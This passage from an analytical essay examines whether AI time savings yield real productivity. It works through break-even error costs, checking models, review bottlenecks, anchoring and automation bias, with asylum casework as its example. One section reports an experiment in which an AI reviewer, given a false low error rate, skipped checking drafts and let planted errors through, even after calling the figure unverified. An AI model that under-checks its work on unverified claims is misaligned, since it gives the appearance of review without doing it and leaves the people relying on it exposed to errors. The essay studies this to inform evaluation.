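Even when people really do save time, they don't necessarily get more work done. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about 18 minutes a day in a 40-hour week. About half reported almost no change. Suh and Oh also asked how much people now produced, taking their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, practically zero.

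Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. This benefits the workers, but it doesn't shorten a queue of cases. The evidence for their conclusion is weaker than the size of the survey suggests, because people estimated both their time and their output, and random errors in either estimate would push the correlation towards zero even if the two were related.

The British evidence is similar. Some Copilot users at the Department for Business and Trade said they put the time they saved into policy work or training, and others said they took a walk at lunchtime. The department found no robust evidence of higher productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had it. In the Australian Government's *Evaluation findings* from its Copilot trial, 40% of respondents said they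 had moved time to work such as mentoring, strategic planning and meeting stakeholders. This work may be worth more than the tasks it replaced, but a time-saved figure doesn't measure its value.

People also use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour, when it would have taken days by hand, hasn't saved days if they would never have built it without AI. For that reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI, rather than how much faster they were working. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, respondents put the gain in value at between 1.4 and 2 times. These figures are also self-reported, so they have the same problems described above.

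In software, researchers can track whether the extra output leads to finished products. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a study by Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI coding tools increased code changes by more than they increased finished projects and releases. More new applications appeared, but total software use didn't rise. O'Reilly reports a similar pattern from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests on code. Test runs rose by 59%, while runs on the main version of the code, from which teams usually release their product, fell by 7% for the median team. A few very active teams could explain part of that contrast. Still, faster coding doesn't help much if the changes have to wait for review.

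Some of the reported savings also come from shifting work to colleagues. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a survey of people who use coding agents, let respondents report hours lost as well as saved. But the question covered only their own tool, so the answers leave out time respondents spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

Small savings are hard to turn into whole extra cases. If an asylum decision takes six hours (the invented figure used earlier), a caseworker who saves 23 minutes on each one has to finish about 15 to free enough time for one more. The saved minutes are scattered over several weeks, between interviews and meetings. To get more decisions from them, a manager would have to schedule more interviews, and the caseworker would have to spend the saved minutes on the next file instead of reading the current one more carefully.

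## How many extra errors cancel a time saving?

Even when a tool saves time and a manager finds a use for it, extra errors can cancel the gain, because someone has to correct them or live with them. Lijo retells a story about Frank Gilbreth, an early efficiency engineer, who tried shaving with two razors at once. This saved him 44 seconds, until he cut his throat and spent two minutes putting on a bandage. At two minutes per cut, the second razor saves time only if it adds fewer than 37 cuts per 100 shaves, since 44 ÷ 120 is about 0.37. The same calculation works for office tasks if someone has counted the errors.

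### The break-even cost of an error

The calculation needs two measurements, both taken on finished work. The first, τ, is the time saved as a share of unaided time. The second, the *excess error rate* δ, is the share of assisted work that contains an escaped error, minus the same share for unaided work. An *escaped error* is one still present when the worker hands the work over for use. Lijo counts anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation. Finding these errors requires a *blind audit*, in which assessors check finished work from both groups without knowing who used AI. δ can be negative if the tool catches people's own mistakes.

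The *break-even error cost*, λ*, is the number of minutes saved per task divided by the number of extra errors per task:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\tau \, E[T_B]}{\delta}$$

Here $E[T_B]$ is the average time a task takes without the tool, so multiplying it by τ gives the minutes saved per task. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. The break-even point is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes per extra error, because three such errors use up the 1,800 minutes saved over 100 tasks. The tool saves time overall only if dealing with an extra error later takes less than ten hours on average.

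The Home Office measured a saving of 23 minutes per asylum case from its summary tool but published no excess error rate. If the summaries caused one extra wrong decision in every 100 cases, the saving would be cancelled if each wrong decision created 2,300 minutes, or about 38 hours, of extra work. With five extra wrong decisions per 100, the figure would be less than eight hours. An appeal takes up the time of a caseworker, lawyers and a tribunal judge, so it could quickly use up eight hours.

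Because δ is usually small and hard to measure, the break-even value λ* can be very uncertain. If assessors audit 200 pieces of work from each group and find errors in 8% of the assisted work and 5% of the unaided, the difference is three percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 8. With an 18-minute saving, λ* could be as low as 230 minutes, or there could be no break-even value because the tool adds no errors. Auditing 2,000 pieces from each group would narrow the range to between about 400 and 1,200 minutes. Pilots with a few dozen audited cases can't estimate λ* nearly that precisely.

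### Faster or slower, better or worse

If a tool saves time but adds errors, or takes more time but removes errors, evaluators have to decide how much time avoiding an error is worth. They don't if it improves both speed and accuracy or worsens both.

| | Fewer errors (δ < 0) | More errors (δ > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Faster (τ > 0)** | Worth using | Worth using if an error costs less than λ* |
| **Slower (τ < 0)** | Worth using if an error costs more than λ* | Not worth using |

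A slower tool can be worth using. If it adds 10 minutes per task but prevents two errors per 100 tasks, λ* is 10 ÷ 0.02, or 500 minutes, so the tool is justified whenever preventing an error is worth more than 500 minutes.

Lijo finds published examples of all four combinations of faster or slower work with better or worse quality. In one writing experiment, people with AI took 40% less time and got higher grades. Physicians in another trial took about two minutes longer per case with GPT-4 but reasoned better. In METR's original trial, programmers were slower with AI and also spent about five minutes more per task fixing work that reviewers had sent back, although the extra fixing could be due to chance. Management consultants with GPT-4 were faster but more often wrong on a task chosen to be hard for it. Their time saving would be cancelled if each extra error did as much harm as losing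 only about 48 minutes. This break-even value is the only λ* Lijo could calculate from the trials he reviewed in which AI improved speed but worsened quality, or the reverse. The physicians' trial reported quality as a score, and dividing minutes by a score doesn't give a value in minutes per error.

The method comes from health economics. When a new treatment costs more than the old one and works better, health economists divide the extra cost by the extra health to get the *incremental cost-effectiveness ratio*. If a drug costs £6,000 more and adds 0.3 years of healthy life (invented figures), the ratio is £20,000 per healthy year. A health service can compare this with the most it is willing to pay. Lijo replaces money with minutes and health outcomes with escaped errors. The table above is a version of the *cost-effectiveness plane*, a chart of these four combinations that Black described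 in 1990.

The ratio has a known problem, which λ* shares. A tool that saves 10 minutes per task and prevents two errors per 100 tasks has a λ* of −500, but so does a tool that wastes 10 minutes per task and adds two errors per 100. An evaluator who publishes λ* without τ and δ could therefore make a tool that worsens both time and errors look identical to one that improves both.

### How much checking is worthwhile?

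Calculating λ* requires no theory of how people work. To explain why a tool might make work both faster and worse, Lijo adds a simple model of a person checking an AI draft.

The draft contains an error with probability *q*. If it does, finding the error takes κ minutes on average, and repairing it takes *R* minutes. A missed error takes up *c* minutes later, often of someone else's time. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600.

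He assumes that looking for an error is like looking for keys in long grass. As long as they are still lost, each further minute has the same chance of turning them up. The chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is then

$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

With κ = 5, the figure is 63% after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen. Each extra minute adds less than the one before, so at some point the checker should stop.

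After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that the next minute turns up an error is roughly $(q/\kappa)e^{-V/\kappa}$. Catching it saves *c* − *R* minutes, because the checker pays for a repair instead of the later damage. Another minute is worth spending as long as the expected saving is more than a minute:

$$\frac{q}{\kappa}\, e^{-V/\kappa}\,(c - R) > 1$$

At the very start, when *V* is zero, this condition holds only if *q* is above a threshold:

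$$q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

In the example, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If fewer drafts than that contain an error, checking wastes more time than it saves. If more do, the best checking time is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\left(\frac{q}{q^\dagger}\right)$$

The best checking time is 15.8 minutes for a tool whose drafts are wrong 20% of the time and 4.3 minutes for one whose drafts are wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error. The better tool makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the reduction in checking cancels the improvement in the drafts. In this model, a better tool improves accuracy only once its error rate falls below the threshold and checking stops altogether.

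Making errors easier to find improves accuracy. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time for the 20% tool drops from 15.8 minutes to 9.6, and the share of errors that escape falls by half. References to the interview transcript could have made errors easier to find in the Home Office tool's summaries, but the tool's designers left them out of the pilot.

### What misplaced trust costs

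Now suppose the drafts are wrong 20% of the time, but the worker believes the error rate is 2% and checks them accordingly.

| Average per task | Worker believes 20% (correct) | Worker believes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 15.8 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Checking and repairs | 17.7 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Share of work with an escaped error | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| Later cost of escaped errors | 5.1 minutes | 50.8 minutes |
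| Total | 22.8 minutes | 56.3 minutes |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.) The over-trusting worker spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but counting the time lost to errors turns that saving into a net loss of about 33.5 minutes. Skimping on checks would save time overall only if an escaped error led to a loss of less than about 160 minutes, and here the loss is 600.

The 12- and 33.5-minute figures are the same for any true error rate above about 8.5%. Below that, a worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold doesn't check at all, and the loss is smaller, for example about 6 minutes at a true error rate of 3%.

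Underestimating a tool's reliability does less harm than overestimating it. A worker who thinks the tool is ten times less reliable than it is wastes only about 7 minutes per task on unnecessary checking. So a worker who is unsure how reliable a tool is should err on the side of distrust.

A manager who wants staff to stop checking would need evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 352 audited drafts of the same kind, all correct, according to the formula Lijo uses for audits with no failures.

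### Which results survive without the assumptions?

The model simplifies a great deal. It assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs always work and that checkers never raise false alarms. It also assumes that the worker decides in advance how long to check and doesn't stop early after finding an error.

Lijo relaxed some of these assumptions. The logarithmic formula for checking time fails if the chance of finding an error changes during the search, as it might when a checker gets tired. If the worker stops at the first error found, the share of errors that escape is no longer constant. It is 0.60% when drafts are wrong 30% of the time and 0.84% when they are wrong 2% of the time, so a slightly larger share escapes with the better tool. But whatever the pattern of detection, a worker who over-trusts the tool never checks longer or lets through fewer errors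 than one who knows the true error rate. This result depends on the other assumptions but not on Lijo's numbers.

The least realistic assumption for real offices is that workers count all the time an error takes up later, including other people's time. A caseworker whose manager tracks cases per week, and who never hears about appeals, has little reason to count it all. Suppose a worker cares about only 60 of the 600 minutes. The threshold rises from 0.85% to 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, so this worker wouldn't check drafts that were wrong 9% of the time, even knowing the true rate. An observer would see fast work with more errors, just as with over-trust. Telling workers how often the tool errs would help if they trust it too much, but not if they have no stake in the outcome.

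Some evidence suggests that people weigh effort against consequences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them. The results are in the direction Lijo's model predicts, but they don't test its formulas.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo's own experiment tested AI models checking AI drafts, and no people took part. The reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft was a short brief with nine figures, giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore count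 as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes) contained an error.

In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, an increase of 22.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 10 to 35). Based on the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes afterward.

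The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the planted error, so errors escaped only when it looked up no such line. In a further version, Lijo told the model to treat claims about the tool's track record as unverified, but errors still got into 17.5% of the briefs. In 26 of that version's 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. If people behave similarly, an on-screen warning won't achieve much.

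Other results fit the model less well. When the instructions gave the true error rate, 96% of reviews checked either all nine figures or none, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase. Checking all nine figures caught every planted error, so the experiment couldn't test whether better tools leave the share of escaped errors unchanged. A reviewer could miss an error in far more places in a 50-page interview transcript.

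In one case in the experiment, checking wasted time and money. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs without making any errors of its own. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and no errors escaped either way. From this result, Lijo could conclude with 95% confidence that Haiku's error rate was below about 2.1%, which is under the 4.5% at which a full check would be worthwhile.

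These results come from one model on one kind of task, and its instructions specified how much each error and each lookup counted against it. People rarely get such instructions. They also get bored, and some worry about the person whose case they are handling, so the 22.5% can't serve as an estimate for an office staffed by people.

### How review time limits a speedup

Even if a tool instantly writes a perfect draft, the whole job takes at least as long as the review. In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of how well AI models do realistic professional tasks, from legal briefs to nursing care plans. In the announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but noted that this counted only the model's running time, not human oversight.

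Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, the paper behind the test, supply the missing figures. On 220 of the tasks, experts reported needing 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was 90 times as fast as the experts, which means about 4.5 minutes per task. If an expert reviews every draft and never has to change anything, the speedup is

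$$\frac{404}{4.5 + 109} \approx 3.6$$

A model that produced its drafts instantly would raise this only to 3.7.

In practice, some drafts fail the review. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the speedup falls to 1.12. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup is 1.39. Both figures probably understate the gain, since many rejected drafts would need only small repairs. The older GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models that Patwardhan and colleagues timed, at 327 times the speed of an expert. But experts rejected so many of its drafts that using it once and fixing the failures would have taken longer than working without it.

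Newer models save more time because experts reject less of their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT‑5.2 matched or beat experts in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT‑5, but worked only a little over 11 times as fast as they did. If experts' working and reviewing times haven't changed, its speedup would be about 2.8 if they accepted every draft, which is lower than GPT‑5's maximum. But if they redo every rejected draft from scratch, its speedup is about 1.5, compared with 1.12 for GPT‑5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports a success rate of 84.9% for GPT‑5.5. Even at 100%, the speedup couldn't exceed 3.7 unless experts also reviewed faster.

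The 109 minutes are a rough stand-in for review time. They come from graders who were seeing the task for the first time and had to rank competing pieces of work and explain their choices in detail. A supervisor who knows the case might need much less time. The comparison also ignores review of the expert's own work. If that review also took 109 minutes, the maximum speedup for GPT-5 would be about 4.5.

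The limit disappears if nobody reviews the drafts, which is becoming a serious option for some tasks. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) compared AI models with 12 junior accountants on well-defined accounting tasks. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 of its attempts at four tasks, each in under ten minutes. On such tasks, a junior accountant's review might add more errors than it removes. But 20 correct attempts show only that the error rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence, and this bound assumes that repeated attempts at the same four tasks are independent.

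For judgment tasks, skipping the review is riskier. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to human work, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", which includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. That is roughly 2% of all its drafts. Using every draft unreviewed would save about 400 minutes per task. If human experts never made such mistakes (nobody measured whether they do), each catastrophic draft would have to waste 400 ÷ 0.02, or 20,000 minutes, to cancel the saving. That is about eight weeks of an expert's working time, before counting any lesser errors. Fixing a disastrous spreadsheet may take much less time than that, but working time is a poor way to value a patient's life.

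### Harms that nobody can price in minutes

A wrongful refusal of asylum can send someone back to torture or death. It is reasonable to object that no number of saved minutes is equivalent to that, and that anyone who proposes a number has misunderstood the harm. The people who save time are also not the people who suffer from the errors.

A department that estimates the later cost of an error will probably use the costs in its own accounts, such as a caseworker's extra hours and a tribunal hearing. That method would assign a high cost to wrongly refusing a claimant who wins on appeal, but no cost to wrongly refusing one who is too frightened or too poor to appeal, even though the second outcome is worse.

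Lijo answers that λ* doesn't set a value on an error. It is calculated entirely from measured times and error rates, and anyone can compare it with the value they themselves put on an error. Suppose an audit showed that a tool saving 23 minutes per case caused one extra wrongful refusal in every 100 cases. An office that used the tool anyway would be accepting one wrongful refusal for every 38 hours of caseworkers' time saved, even if nobody had calculated that figure. A minister who saw the figure could reject the trade without having to say how many hours would have been enough.

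This is a good reason to publish λ*, but nobody has to decide by it. An office can instead set a limit on extra wrongful refusals and consider time savings only for tools that stay within it. Someone has to choose how large an increase an audit must rule out, because no audit can prove that a tool causes no extra errors. If 5% of decisions are wrong both with and without the tool, auditing 2,000 from each group leaves the difference in error rates uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way. A smaller increase takes a larger audit to rule out, which means a longer wait for a tool that may be harmless. But this choice is about how many people the office might wrongly refuse, which is easier to debate honestly than how many minutes of saved time an error is worth.

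The limit should also apply to wrongful refusals separately from wrongful grants. If a tool led to two fewer wrongful grants and two more wrongful refusals per 100 decisions, δ would be zero, and the tool would appear in the table of four combinations to save time without adding errors.

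## What happens to deliberation when a decision takes less time?

Even an exact error rate doesn't show how people reached their decisions. Suppose 60% of the asylum claims in some category should fail. A caseworker who refuses every claim in that category without reading it is right 60% of the time, and an auditor who looks only at outcomes can't tell those refusals from ones made after a day's reading.

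The difference matters because a public authority owes people reasons for its decisions. A claimant who appeals has to show what the caseworker got wrong, which is hard if the letter gives reasons that nobody weighed. A lucky guess also gives no reason to trust the same caseworker with the next claim.

### Signs of deliberation that an evaluator can observe

Nobody can watch another person weigh evidence, but deliberation leaves traces. Each of them can mislead.

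| Sign | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence consulted | Which documents the person opened, and for how long | An open document may go unread |
| Alternatives considered | Options the person noted before deciding | People can list options they never took seriously |
| Reasons given | Whether the written decision links the evidence to the conclusion | An AI tool can write reasons that nobody had |
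| Willingness to revise | How often new evidence changes a first view | Giving in to a wrong suggestion also counts as a change |
| Disagreement in groups | Whether people object, and whether anyone answers them | A polite group may ignore objections |

Political scientists developed the Discourse Quality Index to score what people say in group discussions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the index to online chat. Each message was scored on seven dimensions, including how fully the participant justified a position, how respectfully they treated counterarguments and whether they tried to build consensus.

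The Deliberative Reason Index measures whether a group's members have come to reason about an issue in the same terms. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) explains that participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank a few policies, both before and after the discussion. The index then compares every pair of participants, and it is high when pairs who agree on the statements also agree on the policies, and pairs who differ on one also differ on the other. A group can therefore score well without agreeing, and a courteous group can score badly if nobody takes in what the others said.

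There is some evidence that a better process leads to better outcomes. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, looked for seven symptoms of defective decision-making in how American presidents handled 19 crises, and found that crises with more symptoms tended to end worse. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, found a similar link in 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, using outcome ratings from 21 experts. The situation leaders faced mattered very little. But Schafer and Crichlow coded the process from case-study materials written by people who usually knew how things had turned out, and it is easier to find fault with a decision that is known to have failed.

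### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People can usually decide faster by settling for less evidence. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* reports that researchers have observed this trade-off between speed and accuracy in humans, monkeys, rodents and insects, and in virtually all types of decisions.

The usual explanation is the *drift-diffusion model*. It describes a choice between two options, such as whether a cloud of flickering dots is drifting left or right. Each moment brings a little noisy evidence. The person keeps a running total of the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other, and decides when the total reaches a threshold on either side. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for the results:

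$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2va/s^2}} \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

Here *v* is the strength of the evidence (the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer), *a* is the threshold for stopping, and *s* is the noise. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. A higher threshold takes longer to reach, but it improves accuracy because more of the noise averages out. The table shows results for *s* = 1, with time in arbitrary units.

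| | *v* | *a* | Accuracy | Time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | |
| Lower threshold | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 70% |
| Stronger evidence, lower threshold | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 | 75% |
| Misleading evidence, lower threshold | −2 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.19 | 75% |
| Stronger evidence, same threshold | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 | 37% |

Halving the threshold cuts the time by 70%, but accuracy drops to 73%. If a tool also doubles the strength of the evidence, perhaps by finding the right passage immediately, the time falls by 75% and accuracy stays at 88%. A tool that leaves out one side of a case could make the evidence point just as strongly to the wrong answer. The person would then decide just as fast and be wrong 88% of the time. An evaluator who measured only time couldn't tell these three cases apart.

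In the last row, the person has better evidence but keeps the old threshold. Decision time falls by only 37%, but accuracy rises to 98%. An office that chooses tools by time saved would rank this result last.

Bogacz and colleagues warn of a similar confusion in psychology experiments. When researchers try to make a task harder, they may instead change people's thresholds, and therefore their response times.

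The diffusion model doesn't describe complex judgment nearly as well. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, lists the model's main assumptions: evidence accumulates continuously, the decision has a single stage, the parameters stay constant, and people respond fast. An asylum decision meets none of these assumptions, because a caseworker interviews, reads, researches and writes over several hours, and may think of a new question halfway through that changes which facts matter. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* treats even a task lasting several seconds as an unusual application of the model.

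So nobody should put an office's working hours into these formulas. But a caseworker can either get better evidence or settle for less evidence, so that distinction doesn't depend on the formulas.

### What a summary leads people to see

Whoever writes a summary chooses what its readers see first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by asking 278 people to judge four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after seeing its description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and a third time after seeing whichever of the two they had missed. The researchers reversed the verdict of some summaries while keeping their structure, so that they sometimes conflicted with the reviews.

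Whichever source people read first anchored their opinions, but reviews could still shift an opinion formed from a summary, while a summary couldn't shift one formed from reviews. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so there is reason to doubt the asylum caseworkers who felt that no summary had affected their decisions. Reading the original material afterwards did correct people's views, which is mildly encouraging. But a few product reviews take a minute to read, and a caseworker may have 50 pages of transcript.

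A larger experiment, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated topics. Compared with people who saw no AI summary, those who saw one shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support towards its position.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the consultation with physicians who did not. If the first group had simply adopted the assessment, their notes should have looked different from the second group's, but a classifier trained to separate the two sets did little better than chance. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against occasional harm, because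 comparing whole groups could easily miss a few physicians who overlooked a symptom that the chatbot had left out.

### How an early recommendation anchors a decision

*Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure it with the *weight of advice*, which is how far someone moved towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

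$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

A person who first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Averaging two independent estimates like this is often sensible, though people typically move only about 30% of the way toward the advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied anchoring in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this once alone and again, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. The AI generally improved their accuracy, and its estimate influenced their final answer nearly as much as their own earlier one. But the researchers also measured a 7% rate of automation bias, in which wrong AI advice overturned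 a correct initial assessment.

Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. That can be reasonable, since people's own estimates are also worse when they're rushed. It becomes a problem if an office introduces a tool and raises staff targets at the same time, because staff will then have the least time to notice when the tool is wrong.

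The drift-diffusion model offers a way to picture anchoring. As *From DDMs to DNNs* (2023) explains, a person who already favours one option starts with a running total closer to that option's threshold. If the total starts at *x* instead of zero, the chance of reaching the correct threshold is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-2v(a+x)/s^2}}{1 - e^{-4va/s^2}}$$

Suppose an AI recommendation moves the starting total halfway to the threshold for the decision it recommends, with *v*, *a* and *s* all equal to 1. When the recommendation is right (*x* = 0.5), accuracy rises from 88% to 97%. When it is wrong (*x* = −0.5), accuracy falls to 64%. If the tool is right 90% of the time, average accuracy rises to about 94% and average time falls by 38%. But people whose cases the tool gets wrong are three times as likely to receive a wrong decision as they were without it. An office would see this increase only if it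 scored those cases separately.

Showing the recommendation later may help. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. The support appeared either before or after they gave their own verdict. Incorrect support affected their judgments, particularly when they saw it first.

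AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

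Financial incentives helped only a little. When participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 for each wrong one, those with AI consulted it less and got 17% right, but they still declined to answer only 2% of the time. Because the researchers chose questions that the AI would fail, accuracy fell far more than it would with a normal tool, and people should decline less often when the tool is reliable. But a caseworker's equivalent of "I don't know" is to ask for another document or a second interview. If a confidently worded summary makes that seem unnecessary, the case will also finish sooner.

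### What a fluent draft replaces

People often discover gaps in their reasoning when they try to write it down and can't get from the evidence to the conclusion. Someone who edits an AI draft starts with an argument that already reads well, so they may never notice the gaps.

The evidence for this is indirect. Li and colleagues describe research by Fernbach and others, who found that people overestimate how well they understand policies. Explaining step by step how a policy would work reduced the overestimate and made people's views less extreme. Listing reasons for a position doesn't expose gaps in their understanding in the same way, so people can write a page of reasons and remain just as sure.

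In Li and colleagues' own experiment, discussions were barely better after a writing exercise than after an unrelated video. The experiment put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a controversial policy. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes writing about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others watched the video, and the rest discussed the same questions with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and leave the reasoning to them. Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index than those after the video, so the average chatbot group did better than about 62% of the video groups. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than discussions after writing.

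The result suggests that questions from someone else expose gaps better than writing alone. But the same model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so participants may have picked up a style that it rates highly, although a second model and human checks broadly supported its scores. The experiment also didn't compare people who wrote a decision themselves with people who edited an AI draft, which is the comparison an office considering a drafting tool would need.

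### Designs that spend time on purpose

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that slows people down so that they think a decision through, such as making a clinician commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions if they first had to consider why the suggestions might be wrong. The most effective designs were often ones that users found frustrating or cumbersome.

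The results aren't consistent, however. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the three forcing functions tested reduced the bias. They were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

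A warning takes less time than a forced step but is also less effective. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells with a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of pattern. People without AI misclassified 4% of those patterns. People with AI misclassified 35%, and warning them that the AI could err reduced this only to 32%. The warning had more effect in a second phase, which tested whether people had picked up the AI's mistake. Unwarned participants misclassified 24% of those patterns in that phase, while warned participants misclassified 15%.

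*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of human and AI opinions with 70 American physicians. Each had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a collaborator. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The others answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could compare the two analyses and point out disagreements. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

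| | AI's analysis first | Physician's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Enjoyed working with the tool | 96% | 98% |
| Would use it in their daily job | 96% | 95% |

Physicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The differences in overall score and time between physicians who saw the AI first and those who committed to an answer first could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most for treatment. Without six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the answer-first group took 92 seconds longer per case than the AI-first group, a statistically significant difference. So in this trial, committing to an answer first probably took longer and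 didn't produce better decisions.

One likely reason is that the AI anchored on the physicians' answers, despite instructions to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases where it had received those answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it hadn't received any, its list fully matched a physician's in only 3% of cases. A second opinion adds little if it repeats the first. A designer could prevent the anchoring by running the AI's analysis before giving it the physician's answer, which would take no more of the physician's time.

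The trial can't show whether AI saved time, because Everett and colleagues compared the times of the two orders only with each other. The 75% is the average for the first answers of physicians who later saw the AI, so their improvement to 82% may partly reflect a second look at the case. Revising raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. The survey results suggest that requiring a first answer doesn't necessarily annoy people, but they don't show which order physicians prefer, since each tried only one and all had volunteered for a study of AI.

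### When is the extra time worth it?

Slower decisions aren't automatically better. In the drift-diffusion model with *v* and *s* equal to 1, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 makes a decision take 55% longer and improves accuracy only from 98.2% to 99.8%. In Li and colleagues' study, seven minutes of writing barely improved the average discussion. An office that adds a compulsory pause to every case may also gain little, while people in the queue wait longer.

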